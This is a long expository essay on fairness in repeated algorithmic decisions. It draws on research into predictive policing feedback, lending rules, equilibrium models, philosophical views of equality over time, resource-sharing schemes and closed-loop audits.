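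Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only records of aggravated assault, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. An earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, had repeatedly sent police to minority and low-income areas, and much of the later debate assumed that feedback always works that way. The racial gap narrowed in some of the Baltimore runs. In each of those runs, the program had started by favouring one group's neighbourhoods and was drifting towards the other's, so the gap might have reopened in the opposite direction if the simulation had continued.

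Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so patrols would seem justified in a neighbourhood that police had watched too closely before 2019. They also assumed that a crime had the same 40% chance of being reported in every neighbourhood. They describe work by Akpinar and colleagues that used reporting rates from Bogotá and found that forecasts missed districts where people report less, whatever the true level of crime. Using residents' reports instead of arrests weakens the patrol loop but introduces this error.

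The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses the arrests. Every day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, drew the day's map, and the officers didn't know which. The trial had 510 usable test days across the three divisions.

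The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70). Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the target areas on days when the algorithm chose them. But more crime happened in the areas the algorithm chose, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

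This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately change whom the police arrested, but much weaker evidence about feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not arrests, so the loop in the urn model was mostly absent. The two kinds of map also alternated within the same divisions, so if patrols had gradually distorted the crime records, the distortion would have affected the analysts' maps too, and a comparison between days would have missed it. Semsar and colleagues also note that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrated after long use of the algorithm.

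Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. They also say there may be reason for pessimism if a police force gives the forecasting method data on arrests, or on crimes that officers have discretion over. Mohler, one of the co-authors, helped develop the method, so a replication by others would be valuable.

The trial also measured the effect of patrols on crime, which the urn and the Baltimore simulation leave out. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% when patrols used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts', although the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. If patrols prevent crime, they reduce later reports from the places they visit. This balancing feedback would push patrols back towards other districts.

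### Loans that change the borrower

Better records would not solve the whole problem, because a decision can also change the person it concerns. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what fairness rules do to the credit scores of the people they are meant to protect. In their simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change in score is

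75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank's expected profit is proportional to ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4, so it makes money only if ρ is above four fifths. On average, a loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying therefore helps the borrower but loses money for the bank.

Liu and colleagues plot these effects on an *outcome curve*. The horizontal axis is the share of a group that gets loans, with loans going first to the people most likely to repay, and the vertical axis is the average change in score across the whole group. Suppose group B consists of five equal-sized bands, with the repayment chances below.

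| Share of group B given loans | Repayment chance in the last band added | Expected score change in that band | Average change across group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 0.5 | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −60.0 | −10.5 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to 20% of the group. This can't lower the group's average score, because the bank's threshold for profit is stricter than the borrower's threshold for a higher score, but it leaves out the second band, whose members would gain. The change in average score peaks when the bank lends to 40% of the group, falls back to zero at 82.5% and is negative after that.

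Now suppose the bank must satisfy demographic parity by lending to the same share of each group. It will choose a common rate between the rates it would have chosen for each group, and the smaller group B is, the closer this will be to group A's rate. Any common rate passes the parity test, but the effect on group B depends on the rate. If the bank would have lent to 40% of group A, the common rate lies between 20% and 40%, and group B does better than it would with no rule. If the common rate is 60%, group B's average still rises, but by 9 points instead of the 10.5 it would gain with no rule, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. At 82.5% the average doesn't change, and at 90% it falls by 4.5 points, which they call *active harm*.

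Equal opportunity can also help or harm. It is often more cautious than demographic parity, and Liu and colleagues prove that it can avoid active harm that demographic parity would cause when the two groups' scores have the same spread but different averages. But it can also reduce lending to the group it is supposed to protect. Suppose group B has a few people who are very likely to repay and many who are unlikely to. A profit-seeking bank might lend to 30% of group B and 50% of group A, yet reach 70% of the people who would repay in group B and only 60% in group A. Equal opportunity requires the bank to equalise those last two rates, so it lends to fewer people in group B.

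Liu and colleagues tested the rules on the same 2003 American credit scores as Hardt and colleagues. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking both raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously to everyone that no rule caused active harm, and a fairness rule could do more good. Rules that increase lending also help more often if the bank underestimates how well a group repays, because it then starts by lending that group too little.

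The model covers one round and assumes that a refusal has no average effect on a person's score. *Algorithmic Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, a thesis by Sun (2023), studies repeated decisions and changes in the spread and shape of each group's scores as well as the average. It too finds that common fairness constraints can "backfire" by affecting the groups differently, and that there is generally a trade-off between the decision-maker's gains and the difference in impact between groups.

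### Where repeated retraining settles

After a bank changes its lending rule, people respond, the bank retrains its model, and people respond again. An *equilibrium* is a state that another round would not change. Economists were studying such equilibria long before machine learning. In 1993, Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury used an equilibrium model to ask whether affirmative action would eliminate employers' stereotypes.

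*Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) models a bank that serves several isolated communities and uses one credit-score cut-off for everybody. The communities differ only in the share of people who start out qualified, meaning that they would repay. People copy whatever seems to work for their neighbours, so if qualified people do better than unqualified ones, more people in the community become qualified.

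Let W₁ be the average payoff to qualified people and W₀ the average payoff to unqualified people. In every round, the model multiplies each community's odds of being qualified, the ratio of qualified to unqualified people, by W₁/W₀. This factor is the same in every community because the bank treats everyone alike. If community A starts with 60% of people qualified and community B with 20%, their odds are 1.5 and 0.25, and A's odds stay six times B's in every round. Change stops when W₁ equals W₀. If that happens when half of all people are qualified, and the two communities are the same size, A will end up with about 71% of people qualified and B with about 29%.

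The gap has grown from 40 points to 42, although the bank has satisfied equal opportunity in every round. Raab and Liu also simulated two other rules. Under one of them, demographic parity, the bank approved applicants from the less qualified community at the required rate, so people there had little reason to become qualified. The bank kept lending indefinitely to a group that mostly could not repay, which Coate and Loury had called a "patronizing equilibrium".

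When the bank instead chose the most profitable cut-off for each community, the gap closed. This required a stricter cut-off for the less qualified community, so until the communities converged, a qualified person there was less likely to get a loan than an equally qualified person elsewhere. The rule therefore failed a local fairness test before it produced an equal long-run result. Raab and Liu consider strict isolation between communities their weakest assumption, and they expect that even a little exchange of ideas between groups would remove the persistent gap.

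Lydia Liu, who led the study of credit scores, and a different set of colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about separate rules. In the model by Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, people decide whether to acquire a qualification by comparing its cost with its expected reward. A person invests if

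w × (chance of acceptance if qualified − chance of acceptance if unqualified) > cost

where w is the value of being accepted, and both chances are those for the person's own group. Suppose a job is worth $10,000, and the cost of training ranges evenly from nothing to $10,000. In group A, qualified people have an 80% chance of being hired and unqualified people a 20% chance, so training is worth $6,000 and 60% of the group invests. The employer reads group B's applications less accurately, with chances of 60% and 30%. Training is worth only $3,000 to them, and 30% invest. When the employer retrains, it finds fewer qualified people in group B, and so has less reason to choose a rule that recognises them.

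If the employer could identify qualified people perfectly, both groups would invest at the same rate in the only equilibrium where anyone invested. Otherwise there can be several equilibria, each favouring a different group. Microsoft Research gives the example of a university that admits students by test score. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in another. A cut-off of 1400 discourages the first group from studying, because many of its qualified students would be rejected. Fewer qualified students then score between 1200 and 1500, so the university raises its cut-off to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

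In this example a stricter cut-off weakens the incentive to qualify, whereas in Raab and Liu's simulation it strengthened it. Tightening a rule that accepts nearly everyone mainly excludes unqualified people, so people gain more by becoming qualified, while tightening an already strict rule mainly excludes qualified people, so they gain less. Separate rules for each group can therefore close a gap or make it permanent. Liu and colleagues found that separate rules work well if the employer can assess each group almost perfectly. If it can't, they may keep a group that starts with few qualified people from improving, where a common rule would have helped it.

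Subsidising the cost of qualifying was more reliable, and raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate at equilibrium whether or not assessment was accurate. The subsidy has to help people become qualified, for example by paying tuition at a good school. Other researchers have found that subsidising ways to raise a score, such as test coaching, can harm the group it is meant to help.

### Identical groups and the role of luck

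Raab and Liu's communities started out different. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether lasting inequality can arise between groups that start out exactly alike. In their model, a college has places for 30% of each generation. It admits people of "high type" first, at the same rate in each group, then fills any remaining places from everyone else, also at the same rate in each group. College gives everyone who attends a 90% chance of being a high type in the next generation. A high type who is not admitted has a 40% chance of remaining one, and a low type who is not admitted stays low.

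In this version, feedback closes the gap between the groups. Even if one group starts with 70% high types and the other with 10%, both settle at 27% on average. At that point the college has room for every high type, so it gives its spare places to low types. The group that is behind has more low types, so it gets more of these places.

Convergence can be slow. Near the settled state, a gap in the model shrinks by about 14% per generation, so halving it takes about five generations. If college gave a 98% chance instead of 90%, halving the gap would take about 24 generations. An old inequality lasts longer when college is more effective at passing on advantage. Chance also reopens gaps, especially in small groups. With places for only 10% of people and ten people in each group, nearly all the high types at times come from one group. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that there is no final state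 of parity after which a decision-maker can stop checking.

The next version of the model gave a small advantage to whichever group was ahead. People in that group who didn't go to college had an extra 3% chance of becoming high types, perhaps because they knew more successful people. One group got ahead by chance, and the advantage kept it ahead. By the model's equations, the groups settle at about 35% and 20% high types instead of 27% each. If the extra chance is 15% or more, and every high type who misses out on college stops being one, the group that falls behind eventually gets no college places. The college still treats equally qualified people alike in every round. A second simulation with continuous ability scores gave a similar pattern, and the leading group took about 60% of places even when its advantage was small.

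### What the models take from data

Of the studies above, only the Los Angeles trial observed what happened to real people after decisions by a deployed algorithm, and it did not follow a feedback loop over time. The other studies assumed how each round led to the next and at most took some starting values from data.

| Study | What came from data | What the researchers assumed about the next round |
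| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensign and colleagues, policing urn | Past incidents and estimated drug use in Oakland | Officers discover crime at its true rate, and patrols do not deter it |
| Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore | Recorded crimes | Each officer detects half of nearby crimes, and residents everywhere report 40% |
| Liu and colleagues, credit scores | Scores and repayment rates | Scores rise by 75 or fall by 150, and refusal has no average effect |
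| Liu and colleagues, investment | Credit scores, for a simulation | People weigh the cost of qualifying against their group's expected reward |
| Raab and Liu, isolated communities | None | People copy successful neighbours and never copy other groups |
| Pokharel and colleagues, college places | None | College works equally well for everyone, and the leading group may get a small extra advantage |

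The results of these models can depend on their assumptions. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, lending to everyone in group B would raise the group's average score by 18 points instead of lowering it by 10.5, even with the same repayments. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, an extra chance of 3% determines whether a gap ever closes. They chose that figure to illustrate the effect, not from a measurement.

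Some field evidence supports individual links in these chains. Liu and colleagues cite work by the economist Raj Chetty and others on families who moved to better neighbourhoods, which supports the idea that subsidised opportunity improves people's outcomes. Evidence about a whole loop is much harder to get, because a period long enough for feedback to matter is usually long enough for a lot else to change. The study of credit scores stopped after one round partly because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effect of lending. Semsar and colleagues similarly stopped after 300 days because the pattern of crime would shift and they could no longer attribute a change in fairness to feedback.

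## Fairness in each round or over the whole period

In Raab and Liu's model of isolated communities, the lending rule that eventually closed the gap treated equally qualified people differently until then. Whether the rule was fair depends on the period over which we judge it. The same question comes up with only two people. Suppose Farah and Gus have 10 units of some good to divide in every round, and they take turns getting all 10, starting with Farah.

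| Span that counts | Test | After two rounds | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every round | Equal shares in each round | Fails | Fails |
| Cumulative total | Equal amounts so far | Passes, 10 each | Fails, 20 to 10 |
| Long-run average | Equal averages in the limit | Passes | Passes |
| Final state | Equally well off at the end | Depends on the good | Depends on the good |

Totals and long-run averages give different results when one person gets a head start. If Farah takes the first 10 units and she and Gus split every later round equally, her total stays 10 units ahead, but the gap between their averages shrinks towards zero. Her lead would therefore not count under equal impact, which compares long-run averages. The final state can be unequal even when both the totals and the averages are equal. If the units are money that grows by 10% a round, and Farah receives 10 in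 the first round and Gus 10 in the second, Farah has 11 at the end of the second round and Gus has 10.

Two astronomers can take turns on a telescope without harm, and this may suit both better than splitting every night. But taking turns is a terrible way to allocate insulin, because the person who goes second may die during the first round.

### Whole lives and parts of lives

Philosophers who care about equality have mostly compared people's whole lives. Thomas Nagel wrote that equality should concern people's lives "as a whole, from birth to death". In 1989, Dennis McKerlie challenged this *complete lives view* in *Equality and Time*. On this view, no inequality is wrong, however severe, so long as people later swap places and their totals match. McKerlie suggested comparing people who are alive at the same time, period by period, which he called the *simultaneous segments view*. Larry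 Temkin also examined a *corresponding segments view*, which compares people at the same stage of life, such as childhood or old age, whenever they lived.

Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, test these views on lives divided into four stages. The table below uses two of their cases and adds a third. It measures inequality by adding up the gaps between two people. The two people were born at the same time, so the simultaneous and corresponding views give the same result.

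| Two lives | Gap between whole lives | Sum of gaps, stage by stage | Sum of gaps, best stage with best stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10, 10) | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 0, 0) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 10, 0, 0) | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The first pair, in which each person spends half a life with nothing, is acceptable on the complete lives view. It is objectionable when the lives are compared stage by stage, but that comparison rates it no better than the second pair, in which one person has everything and the other has nothing. Temkin concluded that each view is plausible in some cases and implausible in others. *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) proposed the comparison in the last column, which matches each person's best stage with the other's best, the second-best with the second-best, and so on. This comparison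 rates the first two pairs differently, but Galanis and Veneziani find its ethical basis unclear.

Others drew more drastic conclusions. Klemens Kappel argued that priority for people who are badly off is what really matters, and Michael Huemer argued that equality has no coherent meaning once we divide lives into stages. Galanis and Veneziani reply that the conflicts arise when we rank unequal distributions, and that choosing a target is a separate question. Their target is the corresponding segments view, under which everyone has the same pattern of life. This guarantees equal whole lives and rules out swapping places. It would allow a society to treat the old worse than the young, as long as every generation had its turn at being young. They note that people may have good reasons to object to such a society, but think these reasons concern something other than equality, such as a decent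 minimum for everyone at every age.

Under the simultaneous view, people can be unequal even when they have identical lives. If everyone's life goes (1, 2, 3, 4), for example, the old are always better off than the young. Galanis and Veneziani point out that, on this view, it would be better to adopt a policy that made people alive at the same time equal but left everyone after a certain date with nothing.

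For a system that makes repeated decisions, the most practical disagreement is over whether past allocations should affect the next one. If Farah has received 10 units and Gus none, the simultaneous view splits the next 10 equally, because it "would not compensate for past inequality", while the complete lives view gives all 10 to Gus.

### Borrowing and paying back

People who share computers face the same choice. Suppose A and B each own half of a pool that provides 6 units of computing power each round, and the pool's operator divides them by *max-min fairness*, the engineers' version of maximin. In the first round, only A wants any units, and A wants all 6. In the second round, both want all 6. If the operator applies the rule to each round separately, A gets 6 units in the first round and they split the next 6 equally, so A ends up with 9 and B with 3. If the operator applies it to the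 cumulative total, B gets all 6 units in the second round, and each ends up with 6.

Cumulative max-min seems fairer here, because B lent A 3 units and got them back. But it can also take units from someone who never borrowed any. Suppose that in the first round A wants only its own half, 3 units, and B wants none. In the second round both want 6 again. Cumulative max-min gives 4.5 units to B and 1.5 to A, so that each has 4.5 in total. If A had kept its half of the machines out of the pool, it would have had 3 units in each round, or 6 in total.

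*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) proposes a standard that separates these cases. Everyone starts with zero credits. B gains a credit for each unit B contributed that other people use, and people who take more than their own share lose credits. In a later round, each person's claim is their own share plus their credit balance, which can be negative. Nobody may get more than their claim while someone else who wants more units gets less than theirs.

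| Rule | A wants 6, then both want 6 | A wants 3, then both want 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max-min in each round | (9, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Cumulative max-min | (6, 6) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| Credit fairness, with no units wasted | (6, 6) | (6, 3) |

In the first case, A enters the second round owing 3 units and B is owed 3, so B's claim is 6 and A's is zero. In the second case, neither has borrowed, so they split the 6 units equally. Credit fairness bases repayment on what people have borrowed, whereas cumulative max-min bases it on who is ahead.

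Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule can meet this standard while wasting nothing, ignoring people's identities and giving nobody a reason to lie. In their proof, a user who wants 1 unit in the first round pretends to want none and earns a credit. After five rounds, the user has 4.5 units instead of 4. Applying max-min in each round gives everyone a reason to be honest, since pretending to need less brings no later reward.

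They also simulated the rules with 50 users over 500 rounds, using records of demand from a Google computing cluster. Under cumulative max-min, about 36% of users did worse than if they had kept their own share, while none did under Zahedi and Freeman's rule or under max-min in each round. After adjusting for share size, the user who got least had 8% as much as the user who got most under max-min in each round, 26% under the credit-fair rule and 40% under cumulative max-min. Max-min in each round did best on another measure, which compares users' gains from sharing, so the ranking depends partly on what the operator wants to equalise.

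Loan applicants do not own a share of the bank's money, so someone would have to decide what each is entitled to before starting a ledger. The standard also assumes a fixed set of users. If a bank wrongly refuses someone in 2020 and she never applies again, it cannot compensate her by approving somebody else in 2026.

### How quickly to correct the past

Even when an institution keeps track of the right people, it must decide how quickly to correct past imbalances. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over the past four semesters and must share three courses each semester. If the department splits the courses equally from now on, each semester is fair on its own, but the first lecturer will always have taught five more. If it gives the second lecturer all three courses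 next semester and 2.5 of the three in the following one, both will have taught 9.

Torres and colleagues also consider giving old semesters less weight, since people tend to care more about recent events. They score fairness from 0 to 1. If each semester counts half as much as the one after it, equal splits bring the score to 0.99 in five semesters. If each counts 90% as much, this takes 26 semesters. But the score improves only because the early semesters count for less. The first lecturer has still taught five more courses, so a department that discounts heavily can report that it has corrected an old unfairness when it hasn't.

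Forecasts can also change the best schedule. If the department knows that the first lecturer can't teach in the second semester, it should assign them half a course now and none then, which brings both lecturers to 9 courses. Overloading the second lecturer in both semesters would overshoot. Unequal semesters can therefore be fairer overall than each one looks on its own, if the forecast is right.

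### Trading priority between rounds

In these schemes, the operator works out what each person is owed, whereas *karma* schemes let people decide when to collect it. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022), everyone has a balance of points that they cannot buy or sell for money. When two people want the same thing, such as to cross a junction first, each bids some points. The higher bidder goes first and gives up points, which pass to the person who gave way or to the whole population. People who give way can therefore bid more later.

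The advantage over a fair coin comes from differences in urgency. Suppose two drivers, Hana and Ivo, meet at a junction today and again tomorrow. Going first is worth 1 to Hana and 9 to Ivo today, and 9 to Hana and 1 to Ivo tomorrow. A coin toss each day is fair in every round, and each driver expects to gain 5 over the two days. If each gives way on the day when going first matters less to them, both gain 9. Elokda and colleagues prefer points to money because rich drivers could otherwise pay to go first every time.

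In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 400 people recruited online. Participants played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds, starting with 9 points each and facing a random opponent in every round. Each player's urgency varied at random, and only that player could see it. In some groups it was high half the time, and in others it was high a quarter of the time but more extreme. About 90% of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the rest had stopped bidding actively. Players gained less than theory predicts for perfectly rational bidders, mainly because they bid too much when their urgency was low.

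American food banks already use a similar system to share out donated food. They bid "shares" for the donations they need, and the system redistributes the shares at the end of each day. A karma scheme suits food banks because they return daily, but someone who needs one mortgage in her life could never spend the credit she earned by giving way. Inactive players, like those in the experiment, could also be a problem in public services, because people too ill or too busy to bid may be the ones who need help most.

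### Unequal rounds on the way to a fair state

Ledgers and karma schemes balance gains and losses among people who interact repeatedly. When a lender aims for a fair long-run state between two groups, the people who lose out may not be the ones who benefit. Suppose group B's average credit score is 60 points below group A's. If the lender treats people with equal scores equally, each group's average rises by 6 points a year, and the gap never closes. If it gives people in group B a better chance than people in group A with the same score, group B might gain 9 points a year and group A 3. The gap would then close in ten years, but every round until then would fail a test of individual fairness.

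*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) shows how to work out such a policy in advance. A lending rule sets the chance of a loan for each credit score and, if the designer allows it, for each group. Together with assumptions about repayment and how scores change afterwards, the rule determines the probability that a person moves from one score to another. If these probabilities make the system ergodic, each group's scores settle into a distribution that doesn't depend on where they started. The designer can then search for the most profitable rule that keeps the gap in equal opportunity to at most one percentage point once the scores have settled.

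In a simulation that started from American credit scores, this rule met the target and made only slightly less profit than a lender that ignored fairness. A lender that retrained its model in every round to satisfy equal opportunity ended up lending to everyone. The long-run rule also never changes, so two people in the same group with the same score who apply in different years have the same chance of a loan, which retraining does not guarantee. However, Rateike and colleagues found that decisions could be unfair in the rounds before the system settled.

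Part of the case for accepting those rounds is that they are temporary. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, treat short-term fairness and a fair long-run state as separate requirements. A bank that uses different cut-offs to give two groups equal outcomes may meet the short-term requirement in every round and still leave the gap in their scores as wide as before. They attribute this tension to historical disadvantage, and presume that once the disadvantage is gone, several short-term measures will be easier to satisfy at once. On this argument, accepting unequal treatment for a limited period avoids a permanent conflict.

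The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offers a reason that does not depend on a forecast. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she lists three duties that people today may have because of past injustice. They may have to build more just institutions, compensate victims, or observe limits on how they themselves treat victims. She has developed the third into a duty not to *compound* injustice, which means making an earlier wrong worse by using it, or its effects, as the reason for a new disadvantage.

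The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* explains compounding injustice with two of Hellman's cases. An insurer that charges a woman more for life insurance because her partner abuses her compounds the injustice directly. A lender that refuses a woman because of her low income does so indirectly, if her income is low because employers underpay women. Hellman thinks there is a reason to avoid both decisions, though other reasons may outweigh it.

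The duty has a legal precedent in *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States*, a 1969 case that Hellman (2017) draws on in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*. A federal appeals court stopped a company from using a seniority system that kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs. A seniority rule can treat everyone alike in each promotion round, and it can give everyone the same pattern of life if they all start on equal terms. The court objected because the system "necessarily carries forward the incidents of discrimination into the present".

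This argument applies to cases that a single-round test misses, because a lender with accurate scores can pass it. Hellman points out that better data would help only where past injustice has made the records inaccurate. Where injustice has changed people's actual skills, health or wealth, an accurate decision can still compound that injustice.

But Hellman's duty concerns what a decision-maker does to a particular victim of injustice, so it does not support every policy that aims at equal groups. Group targets are based on averages, so a rule that favours group B would also favour a member of group B whose score no injustice had lowered, and would do nothing for the woman in group A whose poor record results from abuse. Someone who accepts the duty could reasonably want lenders to consider why a person's income is low and still reject different cut-offs for different groups.

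### Objections from today's applicants

The strongest objection to the long-run policy comes from the person it turns down. Suppose that in the third of the ten years, Jo, from group A, is refused a mortgage while someone in group B with the same score is approved. Jo will not apply again. Turn-taking excuses Farah's 10 units in the first round, but it does not excuse this refusal, because Jo never gets a turn. Even on the complete lives view, the fair state in the tenth year benefits other people, not Jo. The policy's benefits might still justify it, but its defender has to explain why Jo should be disadvantaged to achieve them.

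The designer also cannot be sure that the benefits will arrive. A rule can harm the group it is meant to help, as demographic parity does when it leads to too much lending, and a long-run policy needs an accurate model of every later round. Rateike and colleagues tested what happens when that model is estimated from data. They took records of 5,278 people from the COMPAS dataset, simulated how people's features would respond to past decisions, and estimated the effects of decisions from the simulated history.

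| How the designer learned the effects of decisions | Gap in equal opportunity after settling (target: 1 point) | Total gap over 200 rounds, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knew them exactly | 0.9 | 331 |
| Estimated them once from past data | 7.0 | 1,304 |
| Estimated them from past data, then updated | 1.0 | 508 |
| Started with a guess, then updated | 8.0 | 1,541 |

With a single estimate from past data, the long-run gap was about seven times the target. The decision-maker's own gain hardly changed (0.0486 against 0.0489), so a firm watching its profits would have seen no sign of the problem. Updating the estimate with new decisions fixed most of the problem in the simulation, but each update also changes the rule, so people with the same features get different treatment before and after. In real lending, the results would also come in slowly. A loan can run for 30 years, and it is hard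 to defend the assumption that people respond the same way throughout.

The law may also forbid the unequal rounds. Hu and colleagues cite American employment rules as a reason to maintain short-term fairness throughout. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighter promotion test because of a racial gap. The Court held that an employer who takes such a race-conscious step to avoid liability needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. It found that New Haven had none, so the firefighters who had studied for the test and passed it were entitled to have their results count.

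A long-run lending rule that gave people with the same score different chances because of their race would be open to a similar objection, and the lender would be defending it with a forecast rather than evidence of present liability. *Ricci* concerned employment, so it does not settle what a lender or a university may do. The Court also accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races while they are designing it. A 2022 law review article, also called *Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the related argument that a decision to drop an old procedure and a decision to adopt a new one face different legal requirements. An organisation that changes its rule for everyone before the next round is therefore in a different legal position from one that overrides the results of the last round.

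Some methods avoid much of the conflict. Rateike and colleagues distinguish a one-off change to people's scores, such as a subsidy, from a lasting change to the process that produces them. A one-off change affects how the population reaches its final state, but not the final state itself. In one simulated population, a one-off change in the third round brought lending within the fairness target by the seventh, and it stayed there. In another it made the early unfairness worse, so a subsidy has to go to the right people. They also simulated a lasting change, advising refused applicants on how to qualify next time, which raised the approval rate among people likely to repay from about 81% to 94%. A government or bank can pay for either kind of change, so Jo need not lose her mortgage.

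### Whether people keep applying

Every forecast of this kind also depends on an assumption about who comes back. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022) reports two online experiments on this question. Participants played small-business owners who could apply to a bank for up to ten loans. Each application cost 50 coins and each approval paid 100, so applying was worthwhile on average only if the chance of approval was above one half. After each round, participants saw the bank's decision on them and a summary of how it had treated a red group and a blue group.

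In the first experiment, 809 people were randomly assigned to a red or a blue group. A fair system approved 70% of applicants with high credit scores and 30% of those with low scores, whatever their group. An unfair system approved 90% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers in the red group, and 50% and 20% in the blue group.

On average, players rated the two systems as equally fair and stayed for about as long, but the results differed by group. Players in the blue group under the unfair system rated their system 0.7 points less fair, on a scale from 6 to 30, and applied 0.7 fewer times than players under the fair system. High scorers judged the unfair system more harshly. Low scorers rated it slightly fairer than the fair system, mainly because of those it favoured.

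The second experiment separated the effect of a player's own chances from that of the comparison between groups. All 636 players were in the red group and had the same 70% or 30% chance, while the blue group did equally well, worse or better. Players stayed for about the same time in all three conditions, but they rated the system as fairest when it favoured the blue group. Some explained their rating by saying that most people with good credit were getting loans. The combined data from both experiments suggested that people see a system as fairer when it approves more applicants overall.

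Players' views about fairness were therefore a poor guide to whether groups received equal treatment and to whether players would stay. In the combined data, players' own chance of approval was the only feature of the system's decisions that clearly affected how long they stayed. If a policy treats groups unequally in early rounds, members of the group whose chances it lowers may leave. The lender would then have less data on that group and fewer of its members to treat fairly later.

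The experiment can't show how strong this effect would be in real lending. The groups had no history, the stakes were at most a few dollars, and a refusal did not change anyone's later credit score. Gemalmaz and Yin also gave players no reason for the unequal treatment, so they did not test whether people would put up with worse chances for a few rounds if they knew the purpose was to correct a past injustice.

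## The argument for closed-loop audits

A regulator who wants to know whether unequal early rounds were worth accepting, or whether equal ones did any harm, needs to know what those rounds led to. Most audits don't produce that information. A *snapshot audit* tests one system on one body of data at one time, as when an auditor compares two groups' approval rates for last year. A *closed-loop audit* examines how decisions, people's responses and retraining affect fairness over repeated rounds. The case for closed-loop audits has five premises:

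1. The purpose of an audit is to justify trust in what a system does to people.
2. Passing a snapshot audit does not show that a system is fair over time.
3. The effects of feedback are large enough to matter.
4. An auditor can find these effects by examining the loop, and can't find them otherwise.
5. Someone has the access and the authority to act on what the auditor finds.

If all five hold for a system, a snapshot audit falls short of its purpose and a closed-loop audit would do some good. The claim about snapshot audits is close to certain, but the size of the effects and whether anyone can act on them vary by system.

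### What an audit is for

The book *Auditing AI*, reviewed in Guillaud's *Auditer l'IA* (2026), defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. On this definition, the right audit depends on the claim. If a vendor claims only that its tool selected men and women at similar rates last year, a snapshot audit is the right test.

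In practice, companies use audits to support much larger claims. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits to reassure employers. As far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts how well people will do the job. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool, Retorio, found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

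The premise therefore holds where a company or a regulator offers an audit as a reason to rely on a system. A company could avoid the rest of the argument by claiming less, for example by stating on the audit that it covers only one year's selection rates. This would be honest and easy, but nobody would learn what the system does over time.

### What a snapshot leaves open

Several counterexamples show that passing a snapshot audit doesn't guarantee fairness over time. In Raab and Liu's model, for instance, a bank satisfied equal opportunity in every round while the gap between two communities widened.

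Narayanan quotes a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson that gives a related example from real decisions. When Kentucky introduced a risk assessment for pretrial release, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. An audit of the risk scores alone would not have found this gap, because the gap came from how judges responded to the scores.

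Snapshot audits still have some value under this premise. If decisions have no effect on later rounds and the standard has the aggregation property, passing in every round guarantees passing overall. Yearly snapshots would also detect approval rates drifting apart, but they would miss people who had stopped applying.

### How large the effects are

Evidence on the size of feedback effects is much weaker, because most of it comes from models in which researchers chose how each round affects the next. In the urn model of policing, nearly every patrol can end up in one district, but how quickly this happens depends on the crime rates and on whether old records expire. In some simulated Baltimore runs, feedback narrowed the racial gap. The 2026 study of pymetrics followed real applicants but could not establish that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections.

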